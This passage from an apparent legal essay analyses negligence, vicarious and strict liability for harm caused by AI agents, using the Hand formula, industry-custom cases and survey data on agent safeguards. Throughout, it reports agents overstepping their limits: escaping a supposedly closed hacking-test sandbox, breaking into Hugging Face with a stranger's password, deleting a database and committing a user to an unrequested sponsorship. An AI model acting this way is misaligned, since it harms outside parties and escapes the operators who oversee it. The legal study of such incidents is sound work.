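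Earlier incidents strengthen the case for the general description. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors who have read about several break-ins may treat unexpected behaviour by an agent as foreseeable, and as a sign of poor safeguards. California courts have often considered how much earlier incidents matter, mostly in cases about crime on business premises. In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985) the state supreme court refused to make earlier similar crimes a strict requirement, partly because the first victim would then always lose. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993) it added that a landlord would rarely have to hire security guards without such a history, because guards are expensive. For agents, this would mean that an operator should take cheap precautions, such as checking that a test network is closed,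 before anything has gone wrong. The operator would have to take expensive ones, such as having staff watch the agents round the clock, only if there had been earlier incidents.

A jury has to judge operators by what they knew or should have known at the time, so the July attack is not evidence against a company whose agent escaped in June. OpenAI's own sightings in May count against it from that month onwards.

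### Should developers pay for opacity they chose?

Abungu wants courts to go further and relax the foreseeability requirement in the plaintiff's favour. Developers should not be able to defend themselves by saying that nobody can follow what happens inside a large neural network and so nobody could have predicted what their agent did, Abungu argues, because they chose and benefited from the designs that made it unpredictable. Engineers designing a system decide what to specify and what to leave out, which computer scientists call abstraction. Developers chose networks that nobody can read because they perform better than simple models, such as decision trees, that people can check line by line. They also chose to give the agent a goal and let it decide how to reach it.

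The proposal is narrower than the argument behind it, covering only personal injury claims against developers and leaving the rules on breach and proximate cause unchanged. Judges would accept, as a general matter, that agents can injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing something their makers did not intend). In Abungu's example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might end the case by persuading a judge that no one could have anticipated this particular error. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go to a jury, which could still decide that the developer had been careful.

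That rule seems sensible, but the argument from choice gives it little support. No decision tree can book a flight or repair a program, so a developer's only options were to build an opaque agent or not to build one. If building one counts against the developer, it counts equally against careful and careless developers, so the argument supports strict liability. Abungu nearly concedes this, writing that the choices "are the reason the technology functions as it does", and would not require plaintiffs to trace their injury to any particular choice.

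Opacity also had less to do with the July attack than one might expect, since the agents had put their doubts in plain English.

Abungu also answers an objection from the tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who say that liability for unforeseeable harm produces no extra care because nobody can guard against something they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case. That is fair, but it also shows how modest the reform is. It might change very little in California, where judges already have to think in categories, and it would not help Hugging Face, whose loss was not a personal injury.

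### The defence that the agent acted alone

California's legislature has barred a cruder version of the developer's argument. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

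Legislators were acting early, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), mentions no defendant who had won with this defence. Its example of someone trying is a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02.

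The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges would read the bill as barring all evidence about how an AI had behaved. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records September 2025 amendments to clarify this. The final text preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". An operator can still argue that better precautions would not have stopped the agent, that nobody could have anticipated this kind of harm, or that the developer or the victim was partly to blame. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim.

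A company cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and the same evidence could support both arguments. The section probably matters most for causation. If a driver leaves the keys in a car and a thief runs someone over, a court may decide that the thief's free choice broke the link between the driver's carelessness and the injury. Without the section, companies could have tried to argue that an agent's decision breaks the link in the same way. They might also have asked juries to assign the agent a percentage of the fault. The law does not recognise an agent as a "person or entity", so that attempt should fail too, although courts have yet to work through the wording.

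Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the bill's author, calls the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail". The section is simple, but it creates no new duty and does not help someone who has only lost money.

### Whose conduct the court should measure

Even after rejecting the agent's autonomy as an excuse, a court still has to find that somebody's conduct fell below a standard of care. Scholars disagree about whose conduct the court should judge.

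The orthodox approach is to judge the operator's precautions. Herbosch argues that an organisation that deploys an agent must choose one suited to the job and supervise it properly. If nobody can supervise the agent, the court should examine the decisions to deploy it and to keep using it. The agent's behaviour is still useful as evidence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest examining the goals an agent pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and tracing each back to the people who set them.

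The best objection to using negligence is that juries have no standard for judging an operator's precautions. Lior points out that there is no agreement on what precautions an AI company can take, or on how likely and how severe the harm is, and she concludes that negligence is the wrong tool for now. This objection was stronger in 2024, before the incidents of 2026 made a list of precautions fairly obvious, starting with closed networks, narrow credentials and monitoring that a person reviews. A victim still gets nothing if the operator took reasonable care, but the same is true of negligence in car accidents.

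One approach is to judge the agent's own act. Ryan Abbott argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that when a computer takes over a job from people and does it more safely, courts should judge its actions much as they would judge a person's, and the supplier should pay if it falls short. As computers improve, they would become the benchmark. Mihailis Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025) also looks for a negligence standard that courts could apply to AI. Comparing an agent to a person is appealing because jurors know how people ought to behave. If a human security tester had used a stranger's password to get into Hugging Face, jurors wouldn't need an expert to explain why that was wrong.

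But jurors have no human comparison for 1,200 agents trading tips on a message board. Outperforming humans may also not be enough. In Herbosch's example, a doctor who uses an outdated system may be careless because better ones were available, even though the system outperforms human doctors. Comparing systems requires a common measure, which often doesn't exist. For example, one scanner may miss fewer tumours than another but raise more false alarms. Abbott's supporters can reply that the benchmark is meant to change over time, and that breaking into a stranger's server is wrong however fast an agent does it. Another problem is that an agent has no money. If a court finds that the agent behaved unreasonably and makes an operator who took every precaution pay, it has in effect imposed vicarious liability.

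Unlike these proposals, the "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) assesses the developer's design, despite its name. The agent must get confirmation before any high-risk step, show how uncertain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and woke up to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). A confirmation request would have caught this if he had read it. Yao admits that people may get used to these requests and click through them. Yao's answer is to save them for steps that are irreversible or expensive, or that affect outsiders, and to back them up with the periodic checks.

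Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lior would treat agents the same way. Whoever had the most power to influence the agent would count as its principal and would pay, and if several parties shared control, each would be liable for the full amount. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI in place of a human. That seems fair. If OpenAI's own staff had broken into Hugging Face while doing their jobs, OpenAI would probably have had to pay, however well it had supervised them.

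An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee committed, but software cannot commit a wrong because it owes no duties. A court could get around this by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if an employee had done it. That approach is workable, but it would greatly extend liability without fault, and many judges would rather leave that change to a legislature.

Supporters also disagree about how far it should go. Employers are not liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", a serious departure from the job for private reasons. Lior thinks that agents "have no frolics to engage in", because they exist only to carry out tasks. Yao thinks that an agent that drops its user's goal for a different one is on a "computational frolic", which makes the developer responsible instead of the user. Lior's view fits the July attack better, since the agents were still trying to pass the test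 that OpenAI had set them. In California, a user who pleaded a frolic would also come very close to the defense that section 1714.46 forbids, and would do better to argue that the developer was at fault.

Courts will most likely keep judging the operator's precautions, because that requires no new doctrine, and will use the agent's actions as evidence of precautions the operator failed to take.

### Sharing the fault: a small firm and a bought agent

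Suppose a restaurant's freezer is warming up, and the restaurant asks a six-person repair firm to fix it. The firm uses an agent it bought from a software company. The agent searches for the freezer's online controls and finds a panel that still has its factory password, but the panel belongs to a fish wholesaler next door. The agent starts a long defrost cycle, and by morning $100,000 worth of fish has spoiled.

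The wholesaler lost property, so the economic loss rule does not bar its claim. The repair firm, as the operator, could have limited the agent to a list of its customers' equipment, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. The software company, as the developer, sold an agent that would try a factory password on a stranger's equipment and change the settings without asking anyone. The restaurant, as the user, only reported a fault. The wholesaler had never changed the factory password on its equipment.

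A jury might put 45% of the fault on the developer, 35% on the repair firm, 20% on the wholesaler and none on the restaurant. These figures are invented. California would reduce the wholesaler's recovery by its own share of the fault, from $100,000 to $80,000. For losses of this kind, each defendant at fault is liable for the full $80,000. If the repair firm can't pay, the developer pays all of it and can try to recover $35,000 from the firm. In a state where defendants pay only their own shares, the wholesaler would get $45,000 from the developer and might never recover the other $35,000.

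Small changes to the facts could greatly change how fault is shared. If the agent had come with a confirmation step and the firm had switched that step off after a clear warning, most of the fault would move to the firm. In Yao's view, such an informed choice increases the user's share of the blame but does not authorize everything the agent might do. Herbosch would hold deployers more responsible the better they understand the agent, which gives developers a good reason to explain their products' limits. If the restaurant had entered the wrong address for its freezer, it would probably bear some of the fault too.

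Lior expects developers to have most of the control, and therefore most of the liability, at first, with both shifting towards operators as agents become common. Contracts could shift the cost sooner. If the repair firm had agreed to cover the developer's losses when it bought the agent, it could have to pay the developer's $45,000 too. Because the wholesaler never signed that contract, it could still sue both.

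## Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

Once a judge has decided that an operator owed the victim care, the next question is whether the missing precaution was worth taking. Reasonable care has never meant taking every possible precaution. American lawyers usually explain the trade-off between a precaution and the harm it prevents with the Hand formula, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York.

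### The barge

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to fetch a barge from the next pier, but a line between the barges at the two piers was in the way. Two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s moorings to their satisfaction and threw off the line. The tug had backed away about seventy-five feet when all six barges broke loose. They drifted until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon. She tipped over, dumped her flour and sank.

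The men who had adjusted the moorings were careless, but the tug's side argued that the barge's owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases for when a bargee's absence makes the barge's owner liable. He thought there could not be one, because liability depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is negligent if B is less than P times L.

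Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that a barge was more likely to break loose in a crowded wartime harbour, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away, and this bargee had made up a story to explain his absence. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It recovered in full for the hole, because a bargee on board could not have prevented the collision.

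### One precaution at a time

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P in the formula has to be how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. B has to be just as specific. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, quotes the tort scholar Fleming James, who wrote that the burden is that of the particular precaution and not "the value of the enterprise or activity as a whole". Otherwise, an AI laboratory could set the whole value of its research against the risk of an intrusion and justify going without even a firewall.

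Suppose an operator runs agents with network access 10,000 times a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each run has a 1 in 50,000 chance of an intrusion that costs other people $2 million. The operator can expect one intrusion every five years, or $400,000 of harm a year on average. Restricting the agents to a list of approved machines would prevent 80% of that harm. Having people watch the agents round the clock would then halve the remaining harm.

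| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Harm avoided | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting network access | $150,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 | $320,000 | Yes |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | $600,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | No |

An operator that assessed the two precautions together could argue that they cost $750,000 and avoid only $360,000 of harm, so it needed neither. Combining them can also help the plaintiff. If the average intrusion cost $5 million, the package would avoid $900,000 of harm and look worthwhile, even though the monitoring would cost $600,000 and avoid only $100,000 of that harm.

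Reasonable care requires monitoring when intrusions are costly enough. With the network restricted, monitoring prevents 0.02 intrusions a year, so it is worth its $600,000 annual cost once the average intrusion costs more than $30 million. If the average intrusion cost $100 million, the amount Hugging Face demanded in computing, monitoring would avoid $2 million of harm a year, but that demand is not a measurement of harm.

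A firm that makes only 100 runs a year creates $4,000 of expected harm, so it doesn't have to spend more than $3,200 on restricting its network. That may be enough, since a small firm can often add a list of approved addresses to its firewall in an afternoon. But if the restriction costs more, 10,000 such firms could omit it without being careless, and together they would cause about 20 intrusions a year. The developer who sold them the agent could build the restriction in once, and would weigh its cost against $32 million of avoidable harm over a million runs. Htin similarly argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a developer can often make an agent safer for much less than its customers would spend separately.

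### Finding the numbers

The cost of a precaution is usually the easiest number to find, because the operator has invoices and staff records and must hand them over in discovery. B also includes whatever the operator gives up by taking the precaution. For example, the agents in OpenAI's hacking test used outside software packages, so sealing them off completely would have required more preparation or made the test less realistic.

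Htin thinks the burden of a precaution can be impossible to define. If a hospital buys a system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, the burden of having a doctor check its findings "effectively approaches infinity". But this rules out only checking, and an operator that cannot check an agent's reasoning can still limit what the agent can access.

Estimating the probability of an intrusion requires counting both intrusions and runs. California alleges more than 80 losses of control, but that count doesn't give a rate without the number of runs, which OpenAI has not had to reveal. Htin wants companies to report failures and near misses to a central database. Insurers already collect some of this information, and their prices can substitute for an estimate. Htin compares the cost of a precaution with the whole premium, but it is better to compare it with the discount the insurer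 gives for taking the precaution. Experts can also rerun an agent many times with and without a safeguard.

Human monitoring may reduce the harm by less than the assumed half. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to trust it too much and stop paying attention. Htin describes an experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot that had already malfunctioned, ignoring a clearly marked exit. By contrast, the usual software and instructions that OpenAI had left out of its hacking test were very effective in some of its later experiments, and they cost very little to add.

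To estimate L, the size of the potential loss, a plaintiff can point to repair bills and lost business from earlier intrusions. A defendant might answer that the jury should leave out financial losses that no one could recover under the economic loss rule.

### Unknown odds and unlimited losses

Often nobody knows whether the chance of an intrusion is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 5,000. A court can instead calculate how high the chance must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. In the invented example, restricting the network is worthwhile if the chance is above about 1 in 107,000 per run, while adding monitoring is worthwhile only above about 1 in 3,300. If the chance is between those figures, the operator must restrict the network but need not pay for monitoring. The two sides' experts could therefore differ by a factor of 30 without affecting the verdict, as long as both estimates fall within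 that range.

Even after 10,000 runs without an intrusion, an operator can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 3,300 per run. With that evidence, the operator could barely justify having no monitors and could not come close to justifying an open network. The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same and that runs are independent, but the runs in the July attack were not independent.

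The size of the loss is harder to estimate, because one disaster can outweigh hundreds of small intrusions. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. If one agent intrusion in 300 did that much damage, the average loss would rise by about $33 million, enough that the invented operator would need monitors. At a rate of one in 3,000, the increase would be only about $3 million, and the operator would not need them. A handful of incidents is too few to show which rate is right. An operator who doesn't know the rate should look for cheap precautions that limit the size of a disaster, such as an automatic halt when agents start contacting many outside machines.

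Some precautions work only together. Suppose an alarm costs $50,000 a year, and staff who can stop the agents at any hour cost $100,000. Neither prevents any harm without the other, but together they prevent $250,000 of harm. Each would fail the formula alone, so the court has to apply it to the pair. OpenAI had both an alarm and on-call staff on June 27, but the staff saw no need to stop the test. If OpenAI had required them to halt the agents before investigating, it would have lost little more than some testing time.

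### What jurors hear

Judges probably tell few jurors about the formula. Gilles found that standard instructions typically tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard without defining it, while appeal courts typically describe negligence in terms of costs and benefits. Under California's instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes and which doesn't mention probability or cost, people are negligent if they do something that "a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation". *Carroll Towing* had no jury because it was a shipping case.

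Hand did not expect anyone to put numbers into his formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he called attempts to do so "illusory", useful only for showing which factor might decide the case. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test, and says he never applied it. That seems too strong, since in *Carroll Towing* Hand did weigh the crowded harbour against the bargee's need to go ashore. According to Wright, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two later appeal judges who endorsed the formula, could not settle a negligence issue with it either. Gilles reports that courts in most states accept some form of balancing, and that none has clearly rejected it.

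The formula also leaves a value judgment to whoever applies it. Gilles imagines a surgeon who could have ordered $1,000 of tests to avoid a 1% chance that a patient would lose the use of a leg. To decide whether the surgeon should have ordered them, someone must also judge how much the use of a leg is worth. The need for such a judgment is less of a problem when an intrusion causes only financial loss, but it would matter a great deal if an agent disrupted a hospital.

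Lawyers can still use the formula to decide what evidence to collect and how to present it. Gilles would like jurors to hear it, and thinks it would help plaintiffs by making the defendant look like a "penny-pincher". The formula may be most useful where a judge decides without a jury and gives reasons, as would happen with California's Unfair Competition Law claim against OpenAI.

### The harm that is left over

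After restricting its network, the hypothetical operator has taken all the care the formula requires. It still causes an average of $80,000 of harm a year, or one $2 million intrusion about every 25 years. The victim of that intrusion receives no compensation because the operator took reasonable care.

Weil objects that under the formula, people will take too many risks because they do not pay for the harm that remains after reasonable precautions. A careful driver still endangers pedestrians, but has no financial reason to count that danger when deciding whether a trip is worthwhile. Courts also rarely treat the choice of a heavy SUV as careless, even though it is more likely to kill a pedestrian. An operator could likewise run agents more often than is worthwhile, or use a powerful agent with wide access for a job that a simpler one could do.

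Mistakes by courts make this worse. Weil calculates that a selfish defendant will take a $900 precaution that prevents $1,000 of expected harm only if the chance of being held liable after an accident is above 90%. The operator in the invented example would expect to save money by leaving its network open if it thought its chance of having to pay was below 47%. It might well think so, because victims may never find out whose agent attacked them. Strict liability would remove the risk that the plaintiff fails to prove carelessness, but it would not help anyone find an unknown attacker.

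In theory, a court could treat not running the agent as a precaution and weigh the lost value of the run against the harm prevented. Weil says courts do not do this in practice because they cannot measure what a car trip is worth to the driver or a pet to its owner. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that if nobody knows how to prevent an AI's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot name any reasonable precaution the company should have taken.

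Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Both scholars also cite *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a ball from an English cricket ground hit a woman outside her home. Lord Reid wrote that where the game could not avoid putting outsiders at substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all". She lost because the risk was extremely small. (Reid also thought it wrong to consider how difficult precautions would be, though English judges have often done so since.)

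Ramakrishnan is right about what the law allows. But regulators and clinical trials measure a drug's harms, and nobody has comparable figures for agents, so a court would struggle to say that an operator should never have used one. It could more easily decide whether the operator should have waited. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, three days after its agents brought down the package service. A jury could weigh the drawbacks of waiting a few more weeks against the risk of another escape, without putting a value on AI research as a whole.

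### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability would make the operator pay even for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. The law already applies it to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. Some supporters rely on fairness more than incentives. *Just Strict Liability* argues that people who hand a task to a machine that cannot care about others have failed those others, even if handing it over was reasonable.

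Under the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The Second Restatement instead listed six factors for courts to weigh, one of which was common usage.

Of the things operators do, testing agents for hacking ability is the strongest candidate for an abnormally dangerous activity under the Third Restatement, because few companies do it and the agents are dangerous to outsiders. But the July attack fits the Restatement's test badly. The test covers dangers that remain even with ordinary care, and ordinary care, such as a properly closed network, would probably have prevented the attack. The test also requires a risk of physical harm, and copying a company's files does none. Everyday coding agents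 fail the test because so many people use them, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to become common too.

A legislature could ignore these limits, so Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would be bad policy. AI models benefit many people who never pay for them. If a developer had to pay whenever a model's plausible but wrong diagnosis led to a death, it might stop the model from discussing diagnoses, and patients the model would have helped would lose out. Weil would keep strict liability and reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target such subsidies precisely enough. A developer with a general subsidy would still have a reason to block each risky answer.

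This argument is strong for developers who release models to the public but much weaker for operators who run agents themselves. Strict liability would cost the hypothetical operator an extra $80,000 a year, which would hardly stop a laboratory from doing valuable research. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on companies that sell guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. A laboratory that runs its own hacking agents is more like a buyer who fires the gun than the company that sold it.

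Ramakrishnan also considers disasters that would bankrupt the company. Under strict liability, a company has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that it could never pay. Under negligence, it can avoid paying anything by taking enough care. In one example, a developer worth $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A $10 million safety programme would cut the chance to 1%, a $50 million programme to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%.

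In this example, negligence does better than strict liability only if the jury accepts less care than the Hand formula requires. Under strict liability, the developer does best with the cheapest programme, which costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. Its expected cost is $60 million, against $75 million for the middle programme. Under negligence, if a jury would accept the middle programme as reasonable care, that becomes the best choice, at $50 million with no liability. But the Hand formula requires the $200 million programme, because the extra $150 million would prevent another $800 million of expected harm. A developer held to that standard would choose the cheapest programme instead and risk bankruptcy.

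No rule that makes this developer pay only after the disaster could make the best programme worth its cost. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation, so that a court hearing a case about a smaller accident could also charge the company for the much larger disaster it had risked. Ramakrishnan thinks regulators must check companies' precautions in advance, whereas Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, puts liability at the centre. Ramakrishnan's view looks stronger for disasters of this size, because there may be no smaller accident beforehand for a court to punish. An intrusion like July's would not bankrupt a large laboratory, so the argument from insolvency is no reason to exempt the laboratory from strict liability for it.

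Weil accepts that under strict liability, victims who expect to be paid in full may take less care. Hugging Face users, for example, had left credentials exposed on the internet. When neither side was careless, Weil would therefore divide the loss according to how much each contributed to the risk. He would apply ordinary negligence to claims by people who chose to deal with the defendant. PocketOS would have to prove carelessness because it was using the agent that deleted its database, but a stranger whose server an agent attacked would not.

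Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability and proposes two changes that would also help strangers. Developers would owe a duty of care even for purely financial losses when their agent does something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it. And if a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer from the model's behaviour alone that the developer was careless. A laboratory whose agents hacked a stranger would then usually have to persuade a jury that it had been careful, which in practice might be close to strict liability.

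## Proving industry custom and deciding how much it counts

When no one has good numbers for the Hand formula, lawyers usually turn to custom, or what others in the same business normally do. If most operators already take a precaution, it can hardly be impractical, and an operator who skipped it will have trouble explaining why. A defendant who skipped a precaution that hardly anyone takes will argue that reasonable operators don't take it. Learned Hand had dealt with that defense fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, in another case about barges.

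### Two tugs and a gale

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges full of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak and sank. The owners of the coal sued the barge owner, and the barge owner sued the tugs.

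A government station at Arlington broadcast forecasts on the morning and evening of March 8, and the evening forecast was for "fresh to strong" winds. Four other tugs with similar tows had put in at the breakwater that day, and three of their captains testified that they had heard radio reports. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received no forecast. Both had radios on board, but the sets belonged to the captains and neither worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose*, who had "a home made set", admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast.

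No statute required the tugs in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* to carry a radio receiver, so the trial judge, Coxe, looked at industry practice. A captain testifying for the tugs said 90% of coastwise tugs had radios. Coxe concluded that radio use amounted "almost to a universal practice" and that the tugs' owner therefore had a duty to supply working sets.

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, because "One line alone did it" and the other owners left it to their crews. Coxe had counted the tugs that had a radio, while Hand counted the owners who supplied one. A lawyer who gets to define the practice can therefore strongly influence whether a court finds it customary.

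The tugs' owner still lost. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A suitable radio set cost little, was reasonably reliable, and let a tug receive warnings it could not get any other way.

Hand also wrote that some precautions are so imperative that even their "universal disregard" is no excuse. He didn't need to go that far, because, as he noted, "some had them, some did not". When some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, he said, a court can at least say that they were right. This narrower point is probably more useful to someone suing over an agent, since the missing precaution will usually be one that some operators take.

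(The barges were unfit for the sea too, so their owner recovered only half of its loss from the tugs.)

### What a custom proves

In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his rented New York apartment when the glass door shattered and cut him badly. The door looked like safety glass but was ordinary glass. His expert testified that shatterproof doors had been in common use since the early 1950s, and bulletins from safety organisations and federal agencies had warned against plain glass around baths. The landlord's managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords had customarily used plastic or safety glass when they installed or replaced a shower door. The jury awarded Trimarco $240,000, after deducting 40% for his own fault.

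An intermediate court dismissed the claim because, even if landlords did use safer glass for replacements, nobody had warned this landlord about the old door. New York's highest court disagreed in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). Judge Fuchsberg explained that a custom reflects the judgment and experience of many people, and shows that a precaution is feasible in actual use and that the defendant had a chance to learn of it. The practice must be "fairly well defined" in the same business, but it need not be universal.

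But jurors must also find the custom reasonable, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". The jurors could decide that safety glass had become so cheap and common that leaving the old door in place was careless. Trimarco still needed a new trial, because the first jury had heard about a safety-glass statute that did not cover doors as old as his.

Agents will raise the same problem as the old glass door in *Trimarco*. A firm that gave an agent broad access in 2025 may argue that operators customarily restrict only new agents. Under *Trimarco*'s reasoning, a jury could still find it careless to leave the old agent running with broad access if tightening that access would take an afternoon.

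How much weight a custom deserves also depends on who is harmed when it is too lax. The barge owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was a customer who could have hired better tugs, yet the trade was still slow to adopt radios. A stranger whose server an agent enters has no such choice of operator. In *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993), where a drifting barge had damaged a stranger's dock and boats, Judge Richard Posner reasoned similarly that an industry has good reason to protect its customers and much less reason to protect anyone else. Courts should therefore be wary when an operator cites custom in its defense. Custom is better evidence against an operator, because a precaution is probably worth taking if firms take it even though they rarely pay for strangers' losses.

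### Building the proof for agents

A lawyer would first have to define the defendant's industry and the practice said to be customary in it. A laboratory that tests agents for hacking ability is hardly in the same industry as a repair firm that bought an agent to look after freezers. "Monitoring" is too vague a description of a practice, because it can mean keeping a log that nobody reads or running a program that halts the agent within seconds.

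The next step is to collect what the laboratories have published about their safeguards. In a review of its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that the environments for tests of this kind are not connected to the internet. OpenAI also meant its sandboxes to be closed. These statements are good evidence that specialists regard isolation as normal for a hacking test. Both companies failed to isolate their tests, much as the captain of the *Hooper* had a radio that didn't work.

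The practice has exceptions. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in some tests so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI also wants the industry to "evolve the standards for testing environments", which suggests it doesn't regard them as settled.

Like the documents that standards bodies issue, guidance records what specialists recommend, which people may not do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so operators should place checkpoints for human oversight according to an action's risk and how easily someone could reverse it. An operator could cite this to justify not having a person approve every action. A plaintiff could use it as Trimarco used the safety bulletins, to show that the defendant had a chance to learn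 of the danger.

Contracts can be better evidence of custom than guidance, because the companies that sign them are legally bound to do what the contracts describe. A plaintiff can request the defendant's agreements with customers and suppliers in discovery. If many unrelated firms have signed a clause limiting an agent's credentials, the defendant will struggle to argue that such limits are unusual.

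Surveys give the widest view of industry practice, but an expert will usually have to present them and defend how the researchers chose the respondents and who funded the work.

Finally, witnesses can help prove custom. In both *The T.J. Hooper* and *Trimarco*, some of the most damaging evidence of custom came from a witness on the defendant's side. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask an operator's head of security what limits they put on agents in their previous job. After proving the custom, the plaintiff must still show that the defendant departed from it and that the departure caused the harm.

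### What operators do at present

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, without testing the products. Of its 240 safety entries, 135 were blank, which means only that the review found no public information for them.

Information about operators comes mostly from surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a survey of 202 technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees.

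| Type of control | Products, from Staufer and colleagues | Operators, from surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits and isolation | 9 of 30 document an isolated environment | No comparable figure |
| Restricted credentials | 8 of 30 limit what the agent's tools may do | 33% give agents only the access they need (Lagonsin); 43% use shared accounts for agents (Baron) |
| Monitoring | 12 of 30 offer no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 32% run checks while the agent acts (Baron) |
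| Human approval | 3 command-line agents and 4 browser agents ask before sensitive steps | 53% require it for high-impact actions (Baron) |
| Shutdown | 20 of 30 document a way to pause or stop | 49% disable the agent's account; 7% have no clear way to cut off access (Baron) |

Having some way to cut off an agent comes closest to a custom, since so few respondents said they had none. But only 29% of Baron's respondents were very confident that they could cut one off quickly, and having a way to do it doesn't ensure that staff will use it. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test on June 27 but decided not to.

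Human approval is the other candidate for an industry custom. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a second survey by the same alliance, in which 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but require human review of riskier ones, and another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks. Together these make up 77%, which would be enough for a custom in many trades. But each firm decides for itself which tasks are risky, so the practice may not be "fairly well defined". Only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope.

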